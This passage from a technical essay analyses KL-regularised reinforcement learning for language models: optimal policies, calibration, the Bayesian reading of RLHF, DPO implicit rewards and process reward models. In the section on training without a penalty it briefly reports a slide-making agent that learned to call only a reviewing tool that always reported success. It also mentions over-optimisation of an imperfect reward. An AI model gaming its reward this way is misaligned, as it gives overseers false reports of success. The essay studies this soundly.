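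### The best policy under a penalty

For a single prompt with possible responses y, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Now define a new distribution by multiplying each reference probability by a factor that grows with reward:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective cancels π_ref and leaves

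J(π) = β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the single best policy. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this form of the proof for whole sequences of states. A similar formula for single tokens replaces r with the expected value of everything that follows.

On the river questions, the average reward r is 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. If the reference model is calibrated at 0.7, the best odds of A are (0.7/0.3) · exp(0.4/β). For any clue that is right with frequency p, and a reference model calibrated at p, the log-odds of the favoured answer are

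logit(p) + (2p − 1)/β, where logit(p) = log(p/(1 − p))

| Strength of clue (p) | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.515 | 0.520 | 0.560 | 0.885 |
| 60% | 0.647 | 0.691 | 0.917 | almost 1 |
| 70% | 0.777 | 0.839 | 0.992 | almost 1 |
| 90% | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.99996 | almost 1 |

Both terms rise with p, so a stronger clue always gets a higher probability, and anyone who knew β could recover p from the policy's probability. But the policy's probabilities are no longer calibrated. The model is right 70% of the time when it answers A, but its confidence is 0.78 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.01, the 60% and 70% clues leave the other answer with probabilities of about 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁸, so the order is preserved but nobody could detect it by sampling.

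The order also depends on the reference model. The first term is the reference model's own log-odds, whether or not they are calibrated. If the reference model gives A a probability of only 0.10 despite the 70% clue, the best policy at β = 1 gives A just 0.14, less than the 0.515 for the 51% clue. At β = 0.1 the order is right again, with 0.86 for the 70% clue and 0.56 for the 51% clue, because the reward now outweighs the reference model's low probability for A.

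### Reward gaps and reference ratios

Z is the same for every response, so it cancels when we compare two of them. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this to work out what the best policy looks like:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r₁ − r₂)/β)

Under the optimal policy π*, the ratio between two responses' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards. Suppose β = 0.001, a common setting, and the reference model finds two responses equally likely. If one earns 0.1 more reward, π* makes it more than 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty rules out complete collapse, because every response with nonzero probability under the reference model keeps nonzero probability under π*. In this example, however,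 the lower-reward response keeps a probability below 10⁻⁴³, which is zero in practice.

If two responses earn the same reward, the exponential factor is 1, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as in the reference model for any value of β. In the earlier example of primes between 20 and 30, the reference model gave 23 a probability of 0.5 and 29 a probability of 0.3. With a reward of 1 for a prime and a small β, the best policy gives them 0.625 and 0.375, which is still a ratio of five to three.

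When one response has the higher reward and another has the higher reference probability, β determines which one the best policy makes more likely. In an example from GX-Chen and colleagues, two responses have rewards of 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model makes the first almost seven times as likely as the second. The best policy gives the first response the higher probability when β is above about 0.13, and the second when β is below that.

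They count the equal-reward case as a form of collapse, since a right answer that was rare in the reference model stays rare. Their remedy adds reward to the less likely good responses until the best policy gives all good responses the same probability. This is useful for getting varied output, but the unmodified formula is better for finding out what was likely under the base model, because it keeps that model's probability ratios among equally rewarded responses.

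Changing the form of the penalty doesn't restore calibration either. GX-Chen and colleagues replace KL(π ‖ π_ref) with KL(π_ref ‖ π) and derive an optimum in which probabilities are proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)) for a suitable constant Λ. On the river questions at β = 0.1, this optimum gives A a probability of 0.94 instead of 0.99.

### Whether training reaches the optimum

Sinha and colleagues' theorem on collapse assumes that the objective remains expected reward, and its proof differentiates expected reward alone. They state that the theorem holds regardless of KL regularisation, but it does not contradict an optimum between 0 and 1 when the objective includes a KL penalty. Adding the penalty replaces each reward with r − β log(π/π_ref). At π* this adjusted reward is the same for every response, so all advantages are zero and the ratios stop changing. Elsewhere in the paper, they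 claim only that a KL penalty opposes and softens collapse, which fits the formula.

The grid experiment still shows that training can miss such an optimum. If its entropy bonus applied to whole paths, the best policy would choose each of the 42 paths with equal probability. Since 35 of them lead to the easier destination, it would end there 83% of the time. The trained policy ended there almost every time.

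*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) proves that, in the simplest setting, training brings the log-odds to the reference value plus the reward margin divided by β. With the river margin of 0.4, this is the point in the table. The proof gives each prompt its own adjustable logit, whereas a real network shares its weights between prompts. The same paper finds that when a model may decline to answer and loses reward for errors, both the reward gradient and the pull of the KL penalty can vanish.

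Even with separate logits and exact gradients, training can take extremely long to reach the optimum. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a problem with one prompt, where the base model needs at most six samples on average to produce a best response. Average reward rises throughout the first phase of training, yet the probability of a best response falls until it is exponentially small. Recovery then takes exponentially many steps. A KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because a policy can only get close to the highest reward if β is small, and a small β has a noticeable effect only after the probability has become tiny. This is a worst case built for a proof, though they expect the problem to persist in realistic training. Sampling can make recovery even harder. In the small experiments of Lochab and colleagues, a right answer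 that had become too rare to appear in the samples did not recover.

Huang and colleagues recommend regularly replacing the reference model with the latest policy, which allows a strong penalty at each stage. They prove that this avoids the exponential delay for a class of simple models. Replacing the reference also changes what the penalty preserves, because each stage multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again. Ten stages at β = 1 therefore take the river model to the same 0.99 as one stage at β = 0.1. The penalty then controls how fast the policy changes, and the base model's forecasts no longer limit the total change.

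### Reinforcement learning as a Bayesian update

Bayes' rule multiplies a prior probability by the likelihood of the evidence and rescales the results to sum to 1. The formula for π* does the same with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that this is the right way to understand RLHF. Dividing the objective by β gives log Z − KL(π ‖ π*), which is the evidence lower bound. Variational inference normally maximises this bound to find the closest available approximation to a posterior that is too complicated to compute directly.

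Their case begins with the best policy under reward alone, which produces only the top-scoring text. They don't think anyone wants that from a language model, even if the reward captures human preferences exactly. The KL penalty is usually seen as an extra that happens to help, but the Bayesian account requires it, since without it there is no prior.

The Bayesian account also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of approximating it. A developer can approximate the same posterior either by training or by discarding unacceptable samples from the base model and drawing again. If the result is bad, the developer can ask whether the target was wrong or the approximation was poor.

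Korbak and colleagues add that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while methods outside reinforcement learning that minimise divergence from a target distribution work well. They conclude that RLHF succeeds because it minimises such a divergence, and that reinforcement learning is a poor framework for fine-tuning language models.

They acknowledge that in tasks such as translation, people may only want the single best output. One of their replies is that a full distribution lets us measure the model's uncertainty, and that large models are well calibrated. But the evidence for this comes mainly from base models, and the factor exp(r/β) disturbs their calibration. A posterior can therefore be less well calibrated than the base model even if it keeps the variety of the base model's text.

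They also concede that their account doesn't yet explain a pattern in early RLHF experiments. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found that reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model. The formula for π* produces this pattern for small changes from the reference model. If rewards have a standard deviation of s under the reference model, then with a large β the average reward rises by about s²/β at a divergence of about s²/(2β²), so the gain is about s · √(2 · KL). This result describes the optimal policies, and actual training may not stay near them.

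### What the evidence would have to be

A likelihood is the probability of some event. For any reward with a maximum, we can invent a suitable event, in which a device accepts a response with probability exp((r − r_max)/β). Conditioning on acceptance gives exactly π*. Korbak and colleagues describe the evidence as the assumption that the policy is optimal under r, which is also an invented event. Nobody observes it, and the developer sets the strength of the evidence by choosing β. Halving β squares the likelihood, which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice.

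In the river questions, the reference model's 0.7 already reflects all the model's information about these rivers. The average rewards of 0.7 and 0.3 reflect the same clue, so the update counts that clue again without adding any new information. At β = 0.1, this second count has ten times the weight it has at β = 1. A person who went from 70% to 99% confidence this way would be making a mistake, even though each step of the arithmetic follows Bayes' rule.

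With a right-or-wrong reward, the evidence in the Bayesian reading can be a real event, namely that the checker accepts the response. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) shows that as β approaches zero, π* approaches the base model's distribution with all wrong responses removed and the rest rescaled. This is an ordinary posterior given that event. For the primes, it gives the 0.625 and 0.375 above, which are the chances that the base model would have written 23 or 29, given that it wrote a prime. They don't measure doubt about whether 29 is prime.

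On the river questions, this posterior puts probability 1 on A in 700 cases and on B in the other 300. The model can't distinguish the cases, so it must give A the same probability in all of them, and that probability depends on the direction of the divergence. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π ‖ π*), which gives the probabilities in the table, and these approach 1 as β shrinks. Minimising KL(π* ‖ π) would give the average of the targets, which approaches 0.7.

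Kruszewski and colleagues blame the first kind of divergence for the loss of variety in reasoning models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write computer-checkable proofs in Lean, using a family of objectives that runs from one divergence to the other. Objectives near KL(π* ‖ π) gave the best coverage of any method tested, measured by how many theorems the model proved at least once in 256 attempts. Those near the other end favoured success on a single attempt. GX-Chen and colleagues object that the direction of the divergence matters little when a model is flexible enough to match its target exactly. Both positions are compatible with the river example, where the model can't match its target exactly because it must treat questions with opposite answers alike.

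### When the reward is a preference score

RLHF usually fits the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, under which the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂)))

It follows that exp(r₁ − r₂) is the odds that a rater prefers y₁. At β = 1, the natural piece of evidence for comparing two responses is that one rater saw both and chose this one. At β = 0.1, the formula requires ten raters who all made that choice independently. Suppose 60% of people prefer the first of two responses and the reference model finds them equally likely. The best policy gives the first response a probability of 0.60 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1 it therefore rarely gives the response that 40% of people prefer, although nobody consulted any more raters. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls this kind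 of effect preference collapse.

This evidence is about what people choose, which need not be what is true. It can also repeat information that the base model already has. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour familiar text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They use the base model's log-probability as a measure of familiarity and write the reward as

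r(y) = r_true(y) + α · log π_ref(y)

apart from a noise term. Putting this into the formula for π* gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If α is positive, the reference distribution is raised to a power γ above 1, which has the same effect on it as sampling at a temperature below 1. For example, if two equally good jokes have reference probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and α is 0.5, the more familiar joke gets a probability of 0.84 at β = 0.5, where γ is 2, and 0.994 at β = 0.1, where γ is 6. Without the bias, its probability would stay at 0.7 for any β. Sampling at temperature γ would cancel the power but also weaken the effect of the true reward.

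Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using 6,874 pairs of responses from HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and helpfulness. Both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. The response with the higher probability under a base model tended to have the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

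This is good evidence of an association, but equally correct answers can differ in quality. Clear writing may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case part of α belongs in r_true. The estimates also use the average log-probability per token and the dataset's own rating scale, so we can't use them directly in the formula for γ. More data wouldn't remove a real bias. As *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes, a reward model that estimates preferences perfectly can still preserve it.

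### Training with little or no penalty

Kruszewski and colleagues name several reasoning projects that set β to exactly zero, and point out that nothing in the objective then preserves variety. This differs from letting β approach zero, where 23 and 29 keep their ratio of five to three. When β is exactly zero, every split between them is equally good under the objective, and the example in the previous section ended with probabilities of 0.934 and 0.065.

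*Learning to Present* (2026) describes a training run without a KL penalty in which a slide-making agent ended up calling only one tool, which reviewed the slides and always reported success. The missing penalty was only part of the cause, since the reward also included a small bonus for every successful step.

In maths training with GRPO, *PrAg-PO* (2026) found that raising β to 0.04 delayed collapse but substantially lowered accuracy. It is more likely that the penalty slowed the search for better answers than that the optimal policy was inaccurate, and *PrAg-PO* gives a similar explanation. At β = 0.04 and a reward of 1, the formula multiplies the odds of a right answer by exp(25), or about 70 billion, so the optimal policy would almost never be wrong on problems where the model can tell right from wrong.

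Stopping training once the policy has moved a set distance often gives much the same result as an explicit KL penalty, according to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023). But the two are not equivalent for individual probabilities. After 10 units of training without a penalty, the 70% clue had reached 0.885, the optimum for β = 0.34, and the 51% clue had reached 0.535, the optimum for β = 0.20. No single β fits both, so the formula can't recover the strength of each clue.

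### The forecast inside the reward model

The policy's probabilities lose their meaning as forecasts, but the reward model is still trained to predict, usually with log loss on which of two responses a rater preferred. The argument that connects proper losses with calibration therefore applies to it. Bai and colleagues, who used the scores of such models as rewards, treated the calibration of preference models as relevant to reinforcement learning.

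A preference model that forecasts well on a fixed set of comparisons may not do so on text that the policy learns to write later. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a preference model on each half, and used only one for reinforcement learning. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did.

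Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, measured calibration during training. Their judge, a 26-billion-parameter model, estimates without seeing the answer key how likely a response's final answer is to be correct. They averaged the judge's output over both orders of the options and adjusted it with two parameters, fitted on 1,024 labelled responses from other models. They used the result as the reward to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, using GRPO with β = 0.001.

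On 25,600 responses that the policy wrote during training, the judge had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.074. A judge built on the same underlying model but read from its ordinary token probabilities had an ECE of 0.141. The policy's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, about the same as when the answer key supplied the reward. The judge was less reliable on 1,758 problems that the base model mostly failed. Its average probability on those problems was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right.

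A calibrated reward isn't enough to make the KL-regularised objective a principled Bayesian update, though Agnihotri and Kapoor write that calibration does this. If c is the probability that a response is right, a Bayesian update on its being right multiplies the response's prior probability by c, but the objective multiplies it by exp(c/β). For two answers with c = 0.7 and c = 0.3, the Bayesian multipliers differ by a factor of 2.3, while at β = 0.001 the objective's multipliers differ by a factor of exp(400). A calibrated judge can therefore assign 0.7 to A on the river questions while the best policy under its reward puts practically all its probability on A.

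A reward of β log c would fix the mismatch, because exp(r/β) would then equal c. Starting from a reference probability of 0.7, the best policy would give A a probability of 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.845. This is the correct posterior probability that the model wrote A, given that its answer was right, but the probability that A is the longer river is still 0.7.

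## Log-probabilities as soft Q-values and implicit rewards

The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty applies to whole responses, but a language model generates one token at a time, and the best token depends on what might follow it. Under an ideal policy, comparing a token's probability with the reference model's therefore gives information about future reward. Researchers have used such comparisons to score answers and reasoning steps. The scores are often useful, but training rarely meets the conditions needed for them to be forecasts of success.

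### The value of a token

*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) derives the result for single tokens. As before, the state x is the text so far, the action a is the next token, and x′ is the text with that token added. Each token can have a reward r(x, a), though in most training only the last one does.

The KL penalty also divides into tokens. Each one costs β log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)), and the expected sum of these costs over a response is β times the KL divergence. Let V*(x) be the highest expected total, reward minus penalty, that any policy can achieve from x onwards, with V* = 0 once the response has ended. The soft Q-value of a token is

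Q*(x, a) = r(x, a) + β log π_ref(a|x) + V*(x′)

This includes the token's own reward, the part of its penalty that depends on the reference model, and the value of the resulting text. The rest of the penalty depends on the policy, so at each state the best policy maximises

Σ_a π(a|x) · [Q*(x, a) − β log π(a|x)]

The argument for whole responses also works here and gives

π*(a|x) = exp(Q*(x, a)/β) / Σ_b exp(Q*(x, b)/β)

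The maximum equals β times the logarithm of the denominator, and it is V*(x) by definition. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

β log π*(a|x) = Q*(x, a) − V*(x)

Substituting the definition of Q* and moving the reference term to the left gives

β log(π*(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) = r(x, a) + V*(x′) − V*(x)

The left side is the token's implicit reward. If only the last token has a reward, each earlier token's implicit reward is the change in value it causes. Over a whole response, the intermediate values cancel and the implicit rewards add up to r(y) − V*(prompt). V*(prompt) is β log Z, where Z is the constant from the formula for whole responses.

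This also links next-token models to energy-based models, which score complete texts and give each one a probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The best policy has this form, with a score of log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β. Computing this policy one token at a time requires V*, because each token's probability depends on the weight of every text that could follow. A next-token model can therefore give more probability to tokens that lead to good endings, if its network can compute V*.

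### Success chances and soft values

Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and the reference model would succeed with probability s if it continued from the current point. The value is then

V* = β log(1 − s + s · exp(1/β))

This holds because exp(V*/β) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's continuations, and exp(r/β) is exp(1/β) for a success and 1 for a failure.

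Some tokens, such as the first word of a better method for solving a maths problem, might raise s from 0.3 to 0.6. At β = 0.5 the value rises from 0.535 to 0.788, so the token's implicit reward is 0.253. The best policy multiplies its probability by exp(0.253/0.5), or about 1.66. If the reference model gave the token a probability of 0.20, the best policy gives it 0.33.

| β | V* at s = 0.3 | V* at s = 0.6 | Implicit reward | Probability multiplied by |
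|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.322 | 0.624 | 0.302 | 1.06 |
| 1 | 0.416 | 0.709 | 0.293 | 1.34 |
| 0.5 | 0.535 | 0.788 | 0.253 | 1.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.880 | 0.949 | 0.069 | 2.00 |

When β is large, the implicit reward is close to the change in the chance of success, 0.3. When β is small, the multiplier is close to the ratio of the two chances, 0.6/0.3 = 2. So in the ideal case, the ratio between the two models' probabilities contains information about how the chance of success changes.

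The prediction is about what would happen if the reference model finished the response. At β = 0.5, the best policy succeeds 76% of the time from a point where the reference model succeeds 30% of the time. The ratios also leave out the value of the prompt, so they show whether a line of reasoning is better than usual for this question, but not whether the question is easy.

The formula also assumes that success depends only on what the model writes next. On the river questions, success depends on a fact that is unavailable to the model and that later tokens can't change. Training therefore takes an ordinary average of the reward, and the expected reward for answering A is 0.7 at any β. In the earlier example with a poor reference model, the best policy at β = 1 raised the probability of A only from 0.10 to 0.14. Both probabilities look like confidence in B and are poor forecasts, but the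 change in log-odds gives the strength of the clue exactly. The log-odds of A rose by 0.4, which equals the reward margin 2p − 1, so p = 0.7.

### Fitting the ratios to preferences

DPO, the alternative to RLHF that trains on preference pairs, uses this relationship. It gives each response y the implicit reward

m(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

For an optimal policy, m(y) differs from the true reward only by the value of the prompt, which is the same for both responses in a pair. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore gives the same forecast of a rater's choice whether it uses m or the true reward.

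DPO adjusts the policy to minimise the log loss of this forecast on recorded preferences. If 60% of raters prefer y₁, the loss is lowest when m is log 1.5, or about 0.405, higher for y₁ than for y₂. At β = 0.1, this makes the policy's odds of y₁ against y₂ about 58 times the reference model's.

DPO therefore trains a forecast with a proper score, but the forecast is of the rater's choice and is computed from a difference between log-ratios. The loss doesn't score an answer's probability as a forecast that the answer is right, which helps explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found the DPO version of Mistral-7B miscalibrated even though DPO uses a log loss.

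DPO can make preferred responses less likely. The log-ratio, averaged over responses from the reference model, is −KL(π_ref ‖ π), which is negative whenever the two models differ. Developers often create the reference model by fine-tuning on the preferred responses, so Rafailov and colleagues expect those responses to lose probability on average, and observed this in training. The lost probability goes to other responses, possibly including some that no rater has seen.

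They also looked at whether DPO learns which tokens are responsible for a preference. They trained Pythia 2.8B on preferences between summaries of Reddit posts, then altered a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changing the offer from 38k to 250k and the position from entry-level to management. The implicit rewards of individual tokens changed at both errors and stayed about the same elsewhere. The result is encouraging because DPO had learned only from preferences between whole summaries, but it rests on a few examples judged by eye.

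Another experiment used beam search, which extends several of the most probable partial texts in parallel. For an optimal policy, searching for the most probable text is equivalent to searching for the highest sum of reward, reference log-probability and future value. On 256 prompts, GPT-4 chose the model's summaries over the dataset's preferred summaries 10–15% more often when the search used five beams instead of one. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and won less often, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as over-optimisation of an imperfect reward. The improvement fits their theory, but beam search has also long improved translations from models trained only to predict text.

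### Every model is optimal for some reward

We can also run the derivation backwards, treating any language model's logits as soft Q-values and solving for the reward that would make the model optimal. Rafailov and colleagues prove that such a reward always exists. It exists even for a network with random weights, so we learn nothing about a particular model by calling its log-probabilities soft Q-values unless we know the reward from some other source.

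The reward isn't unique either. *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) credits Ng and Russell with showing in 2000 that several reward functions can explain the same optimal policy. Reward shaping is one way to construct them. It adds Φ(x′) − Φ(x) to the reward of each token, where x and x′ are the text before and after the token and Φ is any function of the text that is zero at the end of a response. Over a whole response the added terms sum to −Φ(prompt), which is the same for every response, so the best policy doesn't change. A single reward for the final answer and a series of smaller rewards for progress can therefore produce identical probabilities.

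The size of the implied reward depends on β. Suppose a policy gives A a probability of 0.99 and the reference model gave it 0.70, so the log-odds have risen by 3.75. At β = 0.1, this implies a reward margin of 0.375. At β = 1, it implies a margin of 3.75, which is impossible if rewards lie between 0 and 1. A model trained without a KL penalty has no β, so its log-odds can't be converted into rewards this way. Stopping training early also prevents the conversion, as in the earlier example, where no single β fitted both the 70% clue and the 51% clue.

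Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, nonetheless argue that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a general reward model. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that explains an expert's behaviour. According to *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), their proof assumes that the training text shows near-optimal expert behaviour. Under that assumption the logits are the optimal Q-values for the inverse problem, and the reward of a token is

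r(x, a) = Q(x, a) − V(x′)

*LC-ERD* (2026) gives a similar proof, in which next-token training and the inverse problem have the same solutions.

Without discounting, this reward summed over a complete response equals the value of the prompt plus the log-probability of the response, in units where the temperature is 1, because the other values cancel again. The total therefore ranks answers to a given prompt exactly as the base model's probabilities do. If most of the training text repeats a myth, the myth gets a higher reward than the correct answer.

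Next-token training also doesn't fully determine the rewards recovered for single tokens. Adding the same constant to every logit at one position leaves the probabilities and the log loss unchanged, but it changes Q and V, and with them the recovered rewards of neighbouring tokens. *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues, 2024) adds a term to ordinary next-token training based on differences between successive values, and reports signs that this gives more robust rewards.

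*Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the reward of Li and colleagues with four other methods on four models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Li and colleagues' reward was the least accurate on all four models at choosing the best of several complete solutions to maths problems. With Qwen3-8B it averaged 40.5%, while the others averaged about 47%. On ProcessBench, which tests whether a method can find the mistaken step in a solution, it did better than DPO's implicit reward on the two smallest models but much worse on Qwen3-8B, with an F1 score of 30.8 against DPO's 42.4. Base-model logits therefore seem to contain some information about errors, but training on preferences or marked answers usually adds more.

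### Scoring reasoning steps without step labels

An outcome reward model scores a complete response, while a process reward model scores each step. Projects define a step's score differently. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines it by whether the step is correct. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the probability that the final answer will be right given the steps so far, which is closer to V*. These scores can differ because a model may correct a mistake later or follow a correct step with a bad one.

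Estimating that likelihood directly takes a lot of computation, because the solution has to be completed many times from every step. With ten steps and eight completions per step, each problem needs 80 extra responses. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) avoid this in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* by training a language model on complete solutions marked right or wrong, with m(y) as the score. They then score a partial solution by adding up the implicit rewards of its tokens.

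They prove that this partial score equals

β log E_ref[exp(m(y)/β)]

where the average runs over the reference model's possible completions. The partial score thus lies between the average and the maximum of the final scores that could follow. But the identity holds for any pair of language models, trained or untrained, because averaging probability ratios over all completions gives the ratio for the part already written. It guarantees that partial scores agree with the model's own final scores, but whether those final scores track correct answers is a matter for experiment.

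Yuan and colleagues trained such models on 33,000 maths problems, each with eight solutions from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using β = 0.05. To test them, three language models wrote up to 64 solutions to each MATH500 problem, and the scorer chose the solution whose weakest step had the highest score. The version trained with DPO averaged 50.4% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for single solutions and 47.8% for their own version of Math-Shepherd, a method that completes solutions from every step. Math-Shepherd also required about 39 times as much computation as the version of their method trained with ordinary log loss. Additional training on step labels did not improve the results.

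However, much of the gain didn't depend on the trained ratio. Choosing solutions by their log-probability under Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with no further training and no reference model, gave 45.8%. Leaving the reference model out of both training and scoring gave 50.2%, almost the same as the full method. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had already gone through preference training, so its probabilities may contain some reward information. Still, good ranking is weak evidence for the soft-Q interpretation, since plain likelihood also ranks solutions fairly well.

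DPO produced the best scorer, but the model it trained solved the fewest problems. It lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on MATH500 from 45.2% to 25.8%. Only KTO, which doesn't need paired responses, improved on the original model's accuracy, and it produced the worst scorer. The ratio of two models' probabilities can thus distinguish good solutions from bad ones even when training has made the model worse at writing good ones.

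In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every point once and return to the start. On new graphs, its implicit reward was higher for a valid cycle than for an invalid one 99.3% of the time, but the model never generated a valid cycle itself. They prove that a model can separate right responses from wrong ones by a margin of δ while multiplying the total probability of right responses by no more than exp(δ/β). If that probability starts at 10⁻²⁰, multiplying it by a million still leaves it negligible, so sampling from the model would not reveal what it had learned.

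According to Gao and colleagues, earlier researchers passed these partial scores through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and treated the result as the probability that a step is correct. With a small β, these probabilities can't be calibrated. Averaged over responses from the reference model, the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y) is 1. If half of those responses are right, the ratio can average at most 2 among the right ones, so their average score at β = 0.05 is at most 0.05 · log 2, or 0.035. The sigmoid turns 0.035 into 0.51, even if the response is certainly right. The limit also depends on difficulty, since the average ratio among right responses can reach 100 if 1% are right but only 1.11 if 90% are. The scores can rank solutions to the same problem, but a higher score on a different problem doesn't mean greater confidence.

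### Implicit rewards during reinforcement learning

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) introduces PRIME, a method that uses implicit rewards to train a policy. PRIME starts with two copies of the same fine-tuned model, one as the policy and one as the scorer. The policy writes solutions, an automatic check marks the answers, and the scorer learns from those marks. Training then combines the scorer's token-level rewards with the reward for the final answer.

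With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen maths model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks after 240 steps, compared with 36.9% for training on final answers alone. It reached the same training reward in 40% as many steps. A fixed scorer became less accurate as the policy changed, while one that kept learning became more accurate, so the ratios depend on which policy's responses the scorer has learned from.

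The researchers also treated the scorer's running total as a value, an estimate of the reward the policy would earn, and subtracted it from the final reward as a baseline. This worked much less well than adding the token scores as rewards. An accurate forecast of success should make a good baseline, so the result counts somewhat against interpreting the total as such a forecast. The evidence is weak, though, because an ordinary value network didn't help either, and the scorer's totals are not on the same scale as a reward of 0 or 1.

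*Rewards as Labels* (2026) classifies responses as right or wrong without a separate scorer. Its score is the average log-ratio per token between the policy being trained and the recent version that generated the response. A positive score means that training has made the response more likely since it was generated, so the score measures a recent change in the policy and has no fixed relation to the chance of success.

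Gao and colleagues point out that implicit rewards are not trained the way people use them. Training on complete responses constrains only the total score, so many ways of dividing it among the tokens fit the data equally well. They therefore train the average log-ratio at every point in a response to predict whether the final answer will be right. Compared with the method of Yuan and colleagues, this raised the F1 score on ProcessBench from 25.4 to 39.1 for Qwen3-0.6B and from 42.2 to 45.6 for Qwen3-8B.

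They then tested whether the score predicts success from a given point. They cut MATH500 solutions at random points, took the five most likely next tokens at each, and completed the solution once from each of the 2,500 branches. The score of the text so far distinguished successful from failed branches with an AUC of 0.64, meaning a randomly chosen success outranked a randomly chosen failure 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The change in score from a single token had a correlation of only 0.02 with success.

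Single completions are noisy and one token rarely decides a maths problem, so even an accurate forecast might show a weak correlation here. Gao and colleagues advise against interpreting the one-token change as an estimate of long-run return. They treat it as a local training signal, and adding it to training improved average accuracy slightly. In the ideal formula, the one-token change would be the change in value caused by the token.

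### Rewards tied to wording

An explicit reward model computes its score with an extra output layer on top of a language model, while an implicit one uses token probabilities. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds on the same preferences, using Gemma and Mistral models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On new comparisons from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in only 52% of experiments. On comparisons from other datasets, it was more accurate over 90% of the time, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower on average and 7% lower in the worst case.

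The difference also affected later training. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for two more rounds of DPO, using either the explicit or the implicit reward model to label new responses. On AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, the resulting model beat GPT-4's responses 13.9% of the time with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness to the implicit reward's dependence on specific tokens. The probabilities at each position must sum to 1, so making one token more likely takes probability from others that would fit there, including the opening words of a paraphrase. Training can therefore lower the implicit reward of a paraphrase of a preferred response and raise that of a paraphrase of a rejected one. An explicit reward model computes the reward from the network's internal representation of the whole response, which tends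 to be similar for texts with similar meanings.

The problem affects only some kinds of unfamiliar text. In tests with six models, Razin and colleagues found that implicit rewards did worse than explicit rewards when familiar responses were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better when the subject changed, for example from general chat to maths and code.

A smaller experiment gave the clearest result. Four models learned to prefer agreement with a statement to disagreement, and the researchers wrote four responses of each kind for training. Both kinds of reward model ranked these responses perfectly, even for new statements. On paraphrases of the responses, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only 2% of the time, so they almost always favoured disagreement. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models were calibrated over groups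 of answers with the same meaning. An implicit reward can reverse between two wordings of the same answer, so a low implicit reward isn't good evidence of doubt about what the answer asserts.

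## What the remaining randomness in a policy represents

Reward training rarely removes all the randomness from a policy. Suppose a trained model still gives answer A a probability of 0.7 on a question about rivers. If the model were a calibrated forecaster, answers it gave that probability would be right 70% of the time. But a policy can produce the same number for many other reasons, and someone who sees only the number can't tell which one applies.

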